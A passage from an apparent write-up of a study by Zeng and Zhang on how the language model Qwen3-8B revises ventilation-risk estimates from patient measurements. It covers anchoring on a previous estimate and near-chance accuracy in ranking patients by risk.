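That asymmetry may be reasonable. The measurements changed by roughly equal amounts in both directions, but equal changes need not be equally informative. A fall in oxygen saturation from 96% to 89% is alarming, whereas a rise from 96% to 99% adds little information about a patient who was already getting enough oxygen. Zeng and Zhang did not ask physicians to estimate the same risks, so how much each estimate should have changed is unknown.

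The influence of the previous estimate is harder to defend. The researchers replaced it with an arbitrary number and kept the patient's measurements the same. Raising that number from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 points. Warning the model that the earlier estimate might be wrong slightly reduced its influence but made the predictions less accurate.

Responding to each change in the right direction also did not make the predictions useful. Given one record from shortly before a patient went on a ventilator and one with no ventilation in the next 24 hours, Qwen3-8B would assign the higher risk to the first only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.
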